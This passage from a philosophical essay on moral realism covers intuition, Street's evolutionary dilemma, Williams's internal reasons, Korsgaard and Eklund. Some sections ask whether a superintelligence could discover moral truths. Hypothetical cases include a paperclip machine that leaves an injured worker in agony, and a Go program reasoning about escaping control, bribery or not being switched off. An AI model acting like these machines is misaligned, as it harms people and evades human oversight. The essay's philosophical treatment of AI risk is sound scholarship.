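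Some intuitionists compare intuition with the senses. *Ethics and Perception* discusses Michael Huemer, who thinks that a realist about ethical intuition is no worse placed to answer a sceptic than a realist about sense perception. But eyes work because light travels to them from the things they see, and nothing seems to travel to us from the badness of agony. Parfit's view avoids this problem because it doesn't require value to affect us, just as a pocket calculator can give the right answers although numbers have no effect on it. But the calculator gives the right answers because engineers who knew arithmetic designed it to. If human beings reliably form true beliefs about value, something ought to explain that as well.

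### When careful people disagree

The oldest objection to intuition is that people's intuitions conflict. Stated as an argument against knowledge of ultimate ends, it goes roughly like this:

1. If people can learn what is good in itself by understanding and reflection, those who understand and reflect best should mostly come to agree.
2. Some of the most careful moral philosophers disagree about what is good in itself.
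3. When two of them disagree, at most one is right, and often neither can point to any mistake by the other except the disputed belief.
4. Someone in that position is not entitled to assume that the mistake is the other person's.
5. So neither of them knows the disputed claim by intuition.

Moore and Ross's disagreement about virtue fits this description. Ross could say that Moore was not mature enough or had not given the matter enough attention. But if his only evidence is that Moore disagreed with him, Moore could say the same about Ross.

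Realists sometimes answer that philosophers also disagree about step 4, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to doubt it. This doesn't restore much confidence, because a sensible person doubts two good thermometers that give different readings, even if she knows that philosophers have not agreed on a general rule about disagreement. A better reply is that step 1 allows for time, since self-evident truths need not be obvious and people may need generations to clear away confusion and self-interest. But then disagreement should shrink as they clear these away.

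Parfit hoped that people who knew all the relevant facts and were free from distorting influences would largely agree about reasons. If their beliefs still conflicted deeply, he thought, it would be hard to believe that any of them were responding to truths. In much of *On What Matters*, he tries to show that the main moral theories conflict less than they seem to. He revises Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism until both support rule consequentialism, roughly the view that everyone should follow the rules that would make things go best if everyone followed them.

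In *Responses*, Parfit defends some of these revisions. Kant's formula tests the maxim, or policy, on which a person acts. Parfit imagines an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The egoist's policy is bad, but saving the child is not wrong, so Parfit thinks the formula should not test policies. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and he does not let people add their complaints together. Parfit asks whether doctors should give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. He thinks the thousand could reasonably object that together they would lose 5,000 years.

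These revisions make the theories more plausible to people who share Parfit's judgements about the cases. A Kantian who doesn't share those judgements has not converged with anyone. Even complete agreement about which acts are wrong would not settle why they are wrong, which we need to know to find where the chain of reasons ends. For example, a consequentialist and a Kantian may both condemn torturing a prisoner, the consequentialist because of the prisoner's pain and the Kantian because torture treats a person as a tool.

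Parfit's view that comparisons of value often have no exact answer is a more modest help. Suppose that neither a life of scholarship nor a life of friendship is worse than the other. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the scholar's life would make it the better one. But it may be that neither life is worse even after the improvement, in which case they were not exactly equal. When philosophers disagree about whether knowledge ranks above pleasure, their mistake may be to suppose that there is a precise ranking. This removes some disputes about the order of goods, but not the dispute about whether virtue has any value of its own.

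People agree far more about agony. Parfit, Sobel and Street all accept that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid it, but they disagree about whether this reason ultimately depends on attitudes. So the agreement supports the claim that agony is worth avoiding, but not the realist's account of why.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection can also explain why people agree about agony. Animals that did not mind injury left few descendants. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes such explanations the basis of a general argument against realism:

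1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. A realist must either deny or assert that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If it is unrelated to them, most of our value judgements are probably false, because only an extraordinary coincidence would have made them true.
4. If it is related to them, the relation must be that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp these truths. But there is a better scientific explanation that does not mention them.
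5. So realists must accept either widespread scepticism about value or a poor scientific hypothesis.
6. We should therefore give up the view that truths about value are independent of our attitudes.

In support of step 1, Street points out that people in very different cultures value their own survival, feel special obligations to their children and think they should repay favours. Chimpanzees seem to feel similarly drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, not directly on beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies then shaped people's beliefs. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative,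 but she relies only on the broad outline.

She illustrates step 3 with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but nobody should expect it to.

For step 4, Street contrasts two explanations. The tracking account holds that people believe they should repay favours because the belief is true and because grasping such truths helped their ancestors. Parfit suggested something like this when he wrote that human beings may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. The adaptive link account, which Street prefers, treats the belief more like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The belief leads people to help those who help them, which was useful whether or not the belief was true. This explanation is simpler and makes it clearer why people have these beliefs and not others.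 In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Its defenders still have to explain what the truth of the belief contributed to survival that the behaviour did not.

Antirealists can avoid the dilemma. If what is valuable depends on what people would value after reflection, it is no coincidence that people's values are often correct, however evolution shaped them.

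The most natural reply for a realist is that reflection can correct what evolution got wrong. Ross thought that history might expose some strong moral feelings as relics of forgotten "totems and fetishes". Some people have concluded that a stranger's suffering matters as much as their own child's, a belief that is unlikely to have helped anyone's genes. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she argues that people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and that if most of those are wrong, reflection is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Someone who comes to care about strangers may have begun with the thought that her own pain matters, which evolution would still explain, and then found no relevant difference between her pain and theirs.

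A realist can answer that the belief that pain is bad has independent support. Someone who knows what agony is like can see why anyone should want to avoid it. Evolution explains why people can feel agony and why they readily believe it is bad, but this doesn't show that they have no independent reason to believe it. Evolution also explains why people can count, and this doesn't mean they have no independent reason to believe that two and two make four.

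Street considers a similar suggestion, that people's grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability, as their talent for astrophysics presumably is. She thinks an ability to grasp independent truths about value would have to be so specialised that, like the human eye, it could not be an accidental by-product. This comparison is effective against realists who believe in something like a moral sense, but less so against Parfit and Audi, who think people need only understand propositions and reflect on them. General abilities of that kind were useful to our ancestors for many other reasons. The remaining dispute is whether people can use general understanding to work out what to value in the first place, or only to make their existing values more consistent.

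Street treats pain separately because it is the realist's best case. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the person feeling it does not mind it. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Suppose a new drug makes one of them enjoy it. If his sensation is still a pain, it is hard to believe he has a reason to stop it for its own sake. If a sensation counts as a pain only when the person minds it, then the badness of pain depends partly on an attitude.

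Parfit can accept this, because he already holds that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes. He also holds that having such a sensation is worth avoiding, and that this further truth doesn't depend on our attitudes. Street's argument therefore refutes only a realist who thinks the sensation would be bad even if nobody minded it. But it leaves open how Parfit knows the further truth, since selection would have led people to believe it whether or not it was true.

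Another reply, made in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils are evidence for evolution would then depend on our attitudes, which is very hard to accept. Street's defenders might say that predators ate those who reasoned badly about predators, so selection favoured good reasoning. That explains why people reason in ways that lead to true beliefs about predators, but not how they know that evidence gives them a *reason* to believe something, because lacking that knowledge never made anyone more likely to be eaten.

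Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Darwin adds nothing to the worries that realists already had, whether a certain normative claim is true or false. In his view, a realist can safely deny any relation between selection and truth if the claim is true, and can safely assert one if it is false. Pain illustrates the first case. If pain really is bad, selection has led people to a true belief about it, even though the belief was not selected for being true. This will reassure someone who already trusts her judgement that pain is bad, but not someone who has started to doubt it. Still, nobody can show that memory is reliable without relying on memory either, so this may be as much reassurance as anyone could have.

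Street notes that a dilemma similar to hers about evolution arises for any other cause that strongly influences people's values, if the best explanation of this influence does not mention truths about value. A strict upbringing would be one such cause, and the training of a machine could be another.

### Whether a superintelligence would find out

If there are truths about what is good in itself, a mind that reasons far better than ours might be able to discover them. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a cautious case that an AI could. Philosophy requires few experiments, so an AI would not have to wait for laboratories. Human beings also know things that nobody can check, for instance that stars go on existing after they have moved beyond the visible universe. Natural selection gave people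 general intelligence and some instincts, and philosophical ability followed, although it was not directly selected for. Something similar could happen in a machine, especially if its designers were aiming for it. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

The analogy with evolution assumes that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence. Street denies this for independent truths about value, so in ethics the analogy depends on how well realists can answer her.

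In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) respond to the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity because it would escape human control and might have any goal at all. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, only greater. But the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

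Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. People who worry about such a program suppose it might work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. To think of these things, it would have to consider more than the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then be unable to think that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon can find no principled way to separate the thoughts the program could have from those it could not.

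The philosopher Peter Railton makes a related claim, that moral learning is entangled with other kinds of learning. To predict people's behaviour well, a machine that works among them needs to know what hurts them, whom they trust and what they have promised. It would learn these things the way it learns everything else, and they are most of the facts on which moral judgements depend. This is plausible for the facts, but a machine could store them all as information about what people will do and never form a view about what anyone has reason to do. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to recognise moral facts.

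### Häggström's defence of instrumental intelligence

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument about risk needs only one kind of intelligence. He treats all intelligence as instrumental because he can think of no part of it that does not serve some goal.

He also finds an ambiguity in the idea that a thought is accessible to a machine. A proposition is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that humans can, including whether it is wrong to kill everyone. But greater intelligence makes some false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. So Müller and Cannon cannot assume that a more intelligent machine would accept more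 moral claims. It would accept them only if they were true and it had some way of finding that out.

His next step is less convincing. One of Müller and Cannon's examples is the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. Häggström says that to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the proposition is false. But caring about only one thing doesn't prevent anyone from understanding other questions. A man who cares only about money can understand what it means to ask whether a war was unjust, and he doesn't take "unjust" to mean "unprofitable".

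Häggström anticipates the complaint and tries definitions of "negative utility" that do not mention the machine's goal. The term could mean, for example, that an act breaks more of the Ten Commandments, or that it leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would do both, and then ask why it should care. As Moore would point out, it could also ask a different question, whether breaking the Ten Commandments is bad. Häggström concludes that moral truth could guide the machine only if it exists, every sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

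Häggström also describes how a machine could reflect on its final goal without considering what is good. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips that would result. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if the maximiser agrees to preserve ecosystems. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

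This shows that a machine can reflect on its goals without learning anything about value, but not that it couldn't learn about value in some other way. The maximiser judges beliefs about physics by whether they are true, not by whether they would be good for paperclips, because false beliefs about physics would lead it to make fewer paperclips. False beliefs about value would not reduce its output unless they led it to misjudge how people would behave, and it could prevent that by studying what people believe. So a machine with such a goal might be able to discover that agony is bad but never have a reason to investigate. Häggström thinks that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal, but that nobody knows how often.

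### Answers that nobody can check

Designers can train a machine to find proofs, write programs or make forecasts by rewarding it when the proof is valid, the program runs or the forecast comes true. When they want it to investigate value, they can usually compare its answers only with what people think, which trains it to agree with people.

Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways around this. One is to have philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason rather than on what they conclude. The AIs that reason best would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of Parfit do. But a Kantian and a utilitarian may reason equally well from different starting points, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that the process might never lead to a single answer.

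In the other plan, which the essay credits to Carl Shulman, designers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. The designers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best.

Suppose, however, that two of these machines differ only in that one treats the intuition that agony is bad as evidence, and the other treats it as a quirk of human psychology. They will make the same predictions about everything measurable, including how people in agony behave, so no test in physics or forecasting can show which of them is right. If truths about value have no physical effects, as most people who share Parfit's view believe, no such test is possible. Shulman's plan would remove careless reasoners, which is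 worth doing, but it could not choose between careful ones that start from different judgements about value. The essay concedes that someone who reasons well from the wrong starting points may only become more consistent, which is close to what Street says about human reflection.

### Whether one must have felt pain

Nobody can learn what yellow is from a description, to use Moore's example. If pain is the same, a machine without feelings might know everything about nerves and have read every description of torture, and still not adequately understand the proposition that agony is bad. It could not then be justified in believing it in the way Audi describes, because that justification comes from understanding the proposition.

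Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that today's language models are in this position. They absorb human values from human writing but lack the vulnerable body that he thinks feeling requires. Bentham's Bulldog mentions the same worry and replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions anyway, and that if moral knowledge requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. The second reply has a problem if moral knowledge requires having felt pain, because people would then have to make a machine suffer before it could know whether suffering is bad.

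Intuitions that a machine picks up from human writing could give it secondhand knowledge. People born unable to feel pain know that burns are terrible for others because others have told them. A machine could learn this the same way, but only if the people it learned from were right that burns are bad and had not merely reported that they hated them.

Parfit's account may require less. If the reason to avoid agony is that the person in agony intensely dislikes her sensations, a machine that had never had such sensations could still recognise this fact, provided it understood what disliking something is. It might still fail to see why the fact mattered. Other supposed ends do not seem to depend on feeling in the same way, since a machine could understand what a promise is, or what knowledge is, as well as anyone. An inability to feel would therefore hinder a machine most in the case of pain,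 where human beings are most confident that they know something about value.

### What agreement with an AI could show

An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, and predict what its members will say about a new dish, without believing that any food is really wrong to eat. A superintelligence could do the same for all of human ethics, and would have reason to, because knowing what people approve of is useful for almost any goal. It could then answer moral questions exactly as a wise person would without having any beliefs about what is good.

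As Bentham's Bulldog notes, current AI models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. How much such agreement supports a moral claim depends on how likely the AI would be to agree if the claim were false. Suppose that most human beings accept some moral claim C, and let A be the event that an AI accepts it too. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(A | C is true) / P(A | C is false).

An AI that only reproduces what people have written might accept C with probability 0.99 whether C is true or false. The ratio is then 1, so its agreement is no evidence for C. Suppose a different AI accepts 95% of the true claims that people accept but only 50% of the false ones. Its ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If this AI accepts C, someone who thought C was 60% likely to be true (odds of 1.5 to 1) should raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.9 = 2.85 to 1, a probability of about 74%.

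These numbers are invented, and in practice it would be hard to know which sort of AI one had. In mathematics, people could count how often the AI corrected human mistakes and how often it made new ones, but nobody has a reliable list of humanity's moral mistakes to check its answers against.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for points on which several different AIs agree. That would help if the AIs had learned from different sources, but if they all learned from the same human writing, consulting more of them would be like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to check that it is true. Street's dilemma also applies to AIs. The best explanation of why a language model calls agony bad may be that people have written that it is, and the best explanation of why people wrote this may be that their ancestors survived by avoiding injury. Neither explanation needs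 the premise that agony is bad.

A more impressive case would be an AI that rejected something nearly all its sources took for granted and gave an argument that people accepted after thinking it over. If an AI trained only on writing from a society that approved of slavery concluded that slavery was wrong, it would at least have done more than copy the majority. Street could still say that the AI had only made that society's other values more consistent.

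A machine's moral conclusions would be better evidence about whether realism is true if it had learned physics and biology without reading anything people had written about right and wrong. If it concluded that agony is bad, neither human opinion nor an evolved fear of injury would easily explain why. But people would have to teach it what "bad" means before they could ask its opinion, and if they taught it with examples, they would pass on some of their own judgements. If it never concluded that agony is bad, an antirealist would say there was nothing to discover, and a realist could reply that the machine had never felt pain and may have lacked the experience needed to know that it is bad.

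## Whether reasons hold for an agent that does not care

Suppose a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips runs a factory, and one of its presses closes on a worker's arm. She is in agony. The machine could open the press at once and would make only ten fewer paperclips, out of the millions it makes every day. It can see and hear her, and it knows more about human nerves than any doctor, but it leaves the press closed.

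Her agony could bind the machine in three senses. A reason to open the press holds for the machine if the fact that opening it would end her agony counts in favour of the machine's doing so. The machine knows of the reason if it recognises that this fact counts in favour of opening the press, which takes more than knowing she is in agony. The reason moves the machine if it gives the machine some motivation to open the press, even if the ten paperclips matter more to it.

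A surgeon in 1800 had a reason to wash his hands, although he did not know it. A smoker may know that he has a reason to stop and feel no inclination to do so. The machine might even open the press and free the worker's arm, but only because blood rusts wire, so her agony would not have moved it. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge that he ought to do something without feeling some motivation to do it. That claim is about the link between knowing a reason and being moved by it. Whether the worker's agony gives the machine a reason at all is a separate question, and a famous argument by Bernard Williams implies that it does not.

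### Williams and Owen Wingrave

Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, defends reasons internalism, the view that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it connects with that person's motivations. He distinguishes two readings of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. The statement is false on the internal reading if doing it would serve none of the person's motivations, but on the external reading it can be true whatever those motivations are.

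In Williams's version of the internal reading, a person's motivations include his loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as his desires, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation can also change them, since someone who vividly imagines what a plan would involve may lose his desire for it or acquire a new one. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, because his motivation to do so rests on a false belief. So a person can have internal reasons he has never noticed, and he can be wrong about the ones he thinks he has.

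His main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his present motivations would lead him to enlist. His family still insist that there is a reason for him to do it, so they must mean this in the external sense. Williams argues roughly as follows:

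1. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he intentionally does.
3. An external reason statement about Owen is supposed to be true whether or not anything motivates him to enlist. So its truth alone could never explain his enlisting, though his coming to believe it might.
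4. If Owen came to believe it, he would acquire a new motivation. His family might bring this about with a moving speech, but a defender of external reasons needs more than that. Owen must acquire the motivation because he comes to believe the statement, and he must come to believe it because he is thinking about the matter correctly.
5. So the statement must imply that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would be motivated to enlist, whatever his motivations were at the start.
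6. But rational deliberation has to start from motivations a person already has. If Owen could get from his motivations to enlisting, he would have an internal reason to enlist. If he could not, he has nothing to deliberate from.
7. So external reason statements are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

Williams allows people to call an agent like the machine cruel or selfish, or to say that things would be better if it behaved differently. But he rejects as "bluff" the suggestion that an agent is irrational if it ignores an external reason.

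Williams thinks that when people insist a man has a reason to take his medicine, although he denies any interest in his health, they often suspect that at some level he must want to be well. Nobody has grounds for a similar suspicion about the machine, so it is a clearer case than any human being. On Williams's view, the worker's agony gives the machine a reason to open the press only if her agony affects the supply of paperclips, for example because her screams make the other workers leave.

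The argument is weaker than its fame suggests. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls it "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations and concludes that everyone has misunderstood it. Its main weakness is step 6. A realist can say that a person may deliberate from a fact, such as how much the press hurts, and come to want to open the press because of that fact. People form beliefs this way all the time, by considering the evidence rather than their desires.

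Williams considers a similar reply, that a rational person has a general disposition to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. He answers that this only puts off the problem, because it does not explain what Owen's belief would be about if he came to believe he had a reason to enlist. But this assumes the belief must be about what would motivate him after deliberation. Without that assumption, Williams has not refuted external reasons, though he has challenged their defenders to explain what else the belief could be about.

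Most readers will also think that Owen has no reason to enlist, and a realist can agree. She can say that the family's claim makes sense but is false, because a tradition of soldiering is not a reason to become a soldier. Williams admits that the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. He thinks this is awkward for his opponents, who have to explain why the family's words would mean something different from their own. But it is at least as awkward for step 5, because if an ordinary family can tell a young man that he has a reason without meaning anything about where his deliberation would lead, so can a philosopher.

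### Force without leverage

Parfit replies to Williams in *Normativity* (2006). Williams had imagined a man who treats his wife badly and would go on doing so however well he deliberated. He asked what we add when we say that this man has a reason to be kinder, rather than just that it would be better if he were. Parfit answers that we add the claim that he has such a reason. If that claim meant that the man would be motivated to be kinder if he deliberated rationally, it would indeed be obscure what we could mean by it, since he would not be. But that is only one theory of what the words mean, and Parfit rejects it.

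Williams also asked how external reasons would affect a fanatical Nazi, since he could not see how they would give morality any leverage over him. Parfit replies that one could just as well ask how the wrongness of the Nazis' acts affected them. It may not have affected them at all, and their acts were still wrong. In Parfit's view, Williams assumed that a claim about reasons must either change a person or merely classify him as bad. Someone who says that the machine has a reason to open the press is trying to say something true, and her claim can be true even if the machine never changes. Parfit therefore distinguishes the normative force of a reason, which is how strongly it counts in favour of something, from its motivational force, which is how strongly it influences someone.

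Motivation can also occur without any reason. The philosopher W. D. Falk held that someone ought to do something if thinking about the facts would give him an overriding impulse to do it. Parfit imagines reflecting on all the facts and being irresistibly drawn to eat light bulbs. On Falk's account, he would then be rationally obliged to eat them. The machine would likewise be obliged to keep making paperclips, just because its drive to make them survives reflection.

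The distinction removes one oddity that critics have found in objective value. J. L. Mackie argued that an objective good would have to make everyone who knew about it pursue it, and that nothing else in the universe is like that. Parfit's reasons don't need this power, which makes them less mysterious, but it also means that a powerful machine could know about them without being restrained by them.

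Someone could accept all this and still doubt that the worker's agony gives the machine a reason. Parfit points out that some of Williams's opponents accept external reasons only for caring about one's own future. They would say that the man who refuses his medicine has a reason to take it, but they could agree with Williams that a cruel man has no reason to be kind. The machine has no health to protect and perhaps no happiness to look forward to, so if all of an agent's reasons come from its own well-being, the machine may have none. On Parfit's theory, however, the reason comes from what the agony is like, which doesn't depend on whether the machine cares about the worker.

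Parfit has shown that Williams's argument does not exclude external reasons, but not that there are any. In the same essay he concedes that there may be no irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about reasons that nobody can restate as truths about psychology or anything else.

### Korsgaard's question

In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) agrees with Parfit that a motive can be strong without having authority. She argues that if obligations got their authority from sympathy, people without sympathy would have no obligations and could do no wrong. She makes the same objection to Hobbes, who on her reading based authority on a sovereign's power to punish. On that view, if a criminal gets away with his crime, the sovereign was unable to punish him, so he had no obligation and committed no crime.

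Korsgaard objects that realism asserts the authority of morality without explaining it. She imagines someone who will die if they do what morality requires, and who asks whether they really must. The realist can only answer "yes". He could repeat the arguments that morality requires the act, but the person wants to know what justifies requiring them to give up their life. Korsgaard calls this the normative question.

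Korsgaard thinks realists arrived at their answer by eliminating the alternatives. If morality's authority comes from a promise to obey the law, one can ask why anyone must keep promises. If it comes from God's command, one can ask why anyone must obey God. These questions can go on forever, and the realist stops them "by fiat", declaring that some acts or states of affairs are authoritative in themselves. Korsgaard compares this to an argument for the existence of God. Anything that might not have existed needs something else to bring it into being, and this regress can end only in a being that exists necessarily, which is supposed to be God. Hume pointed out that the necessary being could just as well be matter. Similarly, the realist needs something that nobody can question and finds it in the duties he already believed in.

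Parfit replies by asking what the doubter wants to know. She may want to know whether she has most reason to do what morality requires. If there are truths about reasons, one of them answers that question, though the answer might be no. Or she may accept that she has most reason to face death, but ask why she should do what she has most reason to do. She is then asking for a reason to do what she already has a reason to do, and that reason answers her question.

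She may instead be asking for something that will make her care. Parfit notes that no truth or theory is certain to do that. In Korsgaard's theory, obligation comes from the agent's own will, because people are bound by laws they give themselves when they reflect on what to do. But a doubter can ask why she must obey a law merely because she made it, especially if she now wishes she had not. Parfit quotes Korsgaard's answer that the authority of one's own mind and will is beyond question. A realist says the same about the fact that someone is in agony, and it is hard to see why only the realist should be accused of ending the regress by fiat.

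Korsgaard is still right that needing an unquestionable stopping place doesn't show that one exists, so the regress of justifications alone doesn't establish external reasons. Her comparison with the argument for God is a good objection to a realist who argues from the regress alone, but not to one who starts from the worker's agony and says that this, at least, seems to count in favour of opening the press.

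The two theories also differ about what would settle the machine's case. Parfit's answer depends on what the worker is going through, while Korsgaard's depends on whether the machine can reflect on its own conduct and what laws its will commits it to. If it could reflect, and it endorsed making paperclips whatever the consequences, she would need an argument that the nature of a rational will rules this out. Kant believed there was one. Parfit remarks that Hitler's strongest motives would probably have passed a test of reflective endorsement, although Korsgaard says that endorsement alone does not make an act right.

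### What "counts in favour" could mean

Several philosophers who rejected Parfit's kind of realism thought it was empty rather than false. Parfit recounts R. M. Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare explained that people use "matters" to express concern, so the guest, who was concerned about several things, couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered. Hare then asked his readers to imagine two worlds where people care about exactly the same things, but only one world has values built into it. He could see no difference between them.

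Parfit answers that one could argue the same way against arithmetic. An empiricist might say that 5 + 3 = 8 only because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8, and then ask what would be different in a world where the sum was not a necessary truth but people calculated just as they do here. Nobody can describe the difference, because if the sum is a necessary truth, no such world is possible. Similarly, suffering is either bad in every possible world or, if nothing can be bad, bad in none. So the fact that nobody can describe Hare's two worlds does not show that the realist's claim is meaningless.

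Parfit says in *On What Matters* that nobody can define the concept of a reason in other terms, so people can learn it only by thinking thoughts that use it, such as the thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony. He compares it with the concepts of time and necessity, which nobody can explain without using related concepts either.

His usual example is not much help, because nearly everyone wants to avoid agony. When a person says that she has a reason to avoid it, a listener can't tell whether she means more than that she wants to. Having a reason and wanting can be told apart in the case of the paperclip machine, which does not care about the worker's agony. A realist and a critic may agree about how the machine works, what it will do, how the worker feels and how sorry everyone is for her. The realist then adds that the worker's agony counts in favour of the machine's opening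 the press. The critic replies that he does not understand this further claim well enough to deny it.

He is probably exaggerating. He can see that the claim is incompatible with the view that the machine has reason only to make paperclips, and he knows how a person who accepted the claim about herself would use it to decide what to do. There are also rules for reasoning about reasons, such as that an agent ought to do what it has decisive reason to do, and that an agent with a reason to pursue an end normally has a reason to take the means. But these rules would be the same if paperclips were the only thing worth having. They give the word "reason" a use, but they do not explain why agony should count as a reason and ten paperclips should not.

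### A machine with its own "ought"

Matti Eklund turned this gap into a new problem for realists in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and restated it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). Suppose a community of paperclip machines has a word, "ought*", that plays the same role in their lives as "ought" plays in ours. They use it to settle what to do and to criticise one another. But it is true of different acts, those that lead to the most paperclips. Human beings know that the machine ought to open the press, and the machines know that it ought* to keep the press closed. These statements do not contradict each other, and both may be true whatever anyone thinks.

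A human being may object that the machines ought to be guided by what they ought to do. That is true, but human beings also ought* to be guided by what they ought* to do. If someone says that there are better reasons to use the human concept, the machines can reply that there are better reasons* to use theirs. Eklund, borrowing from Tristram McPherson, calls this an "alarming symmetry". Neither community has to be wrong about any fact, unlike a community that falls off cliffs because it has false beliefs about them.

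Eklund separates two kinds of realist. A mere realist holds that some statements about what people ought to do are true independently of anyone's attitudes. She has no problem here, because she can accept truths about what one ought* to do as well. An ardent realist wants more. According to Drake (2020), in a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, the motivation for ardent realism is the thought that reality itself values certain ways of valuing and acting. An ardent realist therefore has to say that "ought" is privileged over "ought*", and Eklund argues that she cannot explain what this means:

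- If "privileged" is a normative word, meaning for instance "such that we ought to use it", the machines will have a matching word, and their concept will be privileged*.
- If "privileged" is a descriptive word, meaning for instance "simpler", someone deciding how to live can ask why simplicity should settle the matter. A rival could also propose some other description, and the ardent realist could not say that people *ought* to care more about hers without starting the problem again.

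One response is to deny that "ought*" is possible. Perhaps any word that plays the role of "ought" must refer to the same property, whoever uses it. The machines would then be talking about what one ought to do, and either they or human beings would be wrong about the press. This fits the common impression that the two sides disagree. But on many theories, what a word refers to also depends on what causes people to use it or on the beliefs they associate with it, so the machines' word could easily refer to something else. Even if a word's role does determine what it refers to, an ardent realist still has to show that the property "ought" refers to favours the worker. And a community could have normative concepts too unlike ours to count as versions of "ought", in which case one could still wonder which set of concepts to live by.

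McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this theory of reference would do nothing to secure ardent realism anyway, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund without it. Another review of Eklund's book (2019) recommends that they start from people's impression that normativity has built-in authority to guide them. That may well be what ardent realists have in mind. But if "ought*" plays the same role for the machines, they might well have the same impression of it, and the ardent realist would have to argue that only the human impression is accurate.

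The human concept therefore seems to be privileged only by a standard that already favours it. How much this matters depends on what one wanted from realism. The machine still has a reason to open the press, and the existence of a reason* to keep it closed does not cancel this, just as a move's being legal in draughts does not make it legal in chess. Someone who says that agony matters is using her own concept, the only one with which she can say it, but she can no longer hope to add that something independent of that concept favours the worker. Eklund is inclined to think that there is no further fact. Some philosophers conclude that once people know what they ought to do and what they ought* to do, they can only decide which to do, and that this decision is neither true nor false.

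A realist about ends could accept that, but it weakens what she can say about the machine. She wanted to show that an agent that ignores agony has missed something. If the machines have their own concept and apply it perfectly, it is no longer clear that they have missed anything, except that they don't ask the question human beings ask.

However, a real machine might not be in this position. "Ought*" is more than a goal, because an agent that has this concept can deliberate about what it ought* to do and criticise itself for getting it wrong. A machine that only predicts how many paperclips each option will produce and picks the highest may have no normative concept at all.

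### What a thermostat lacks

If a nursery thermostat fails and a baby begins to freeze, the cold is bad for the baby, and anyone in the house has a reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat has no such reason, although it is in the best position to help. So being able to help is not enough to give something a reason. A realist who thinks the machine has a reason to open the press needs to explain why the thermostat has no reason to warm the baby.

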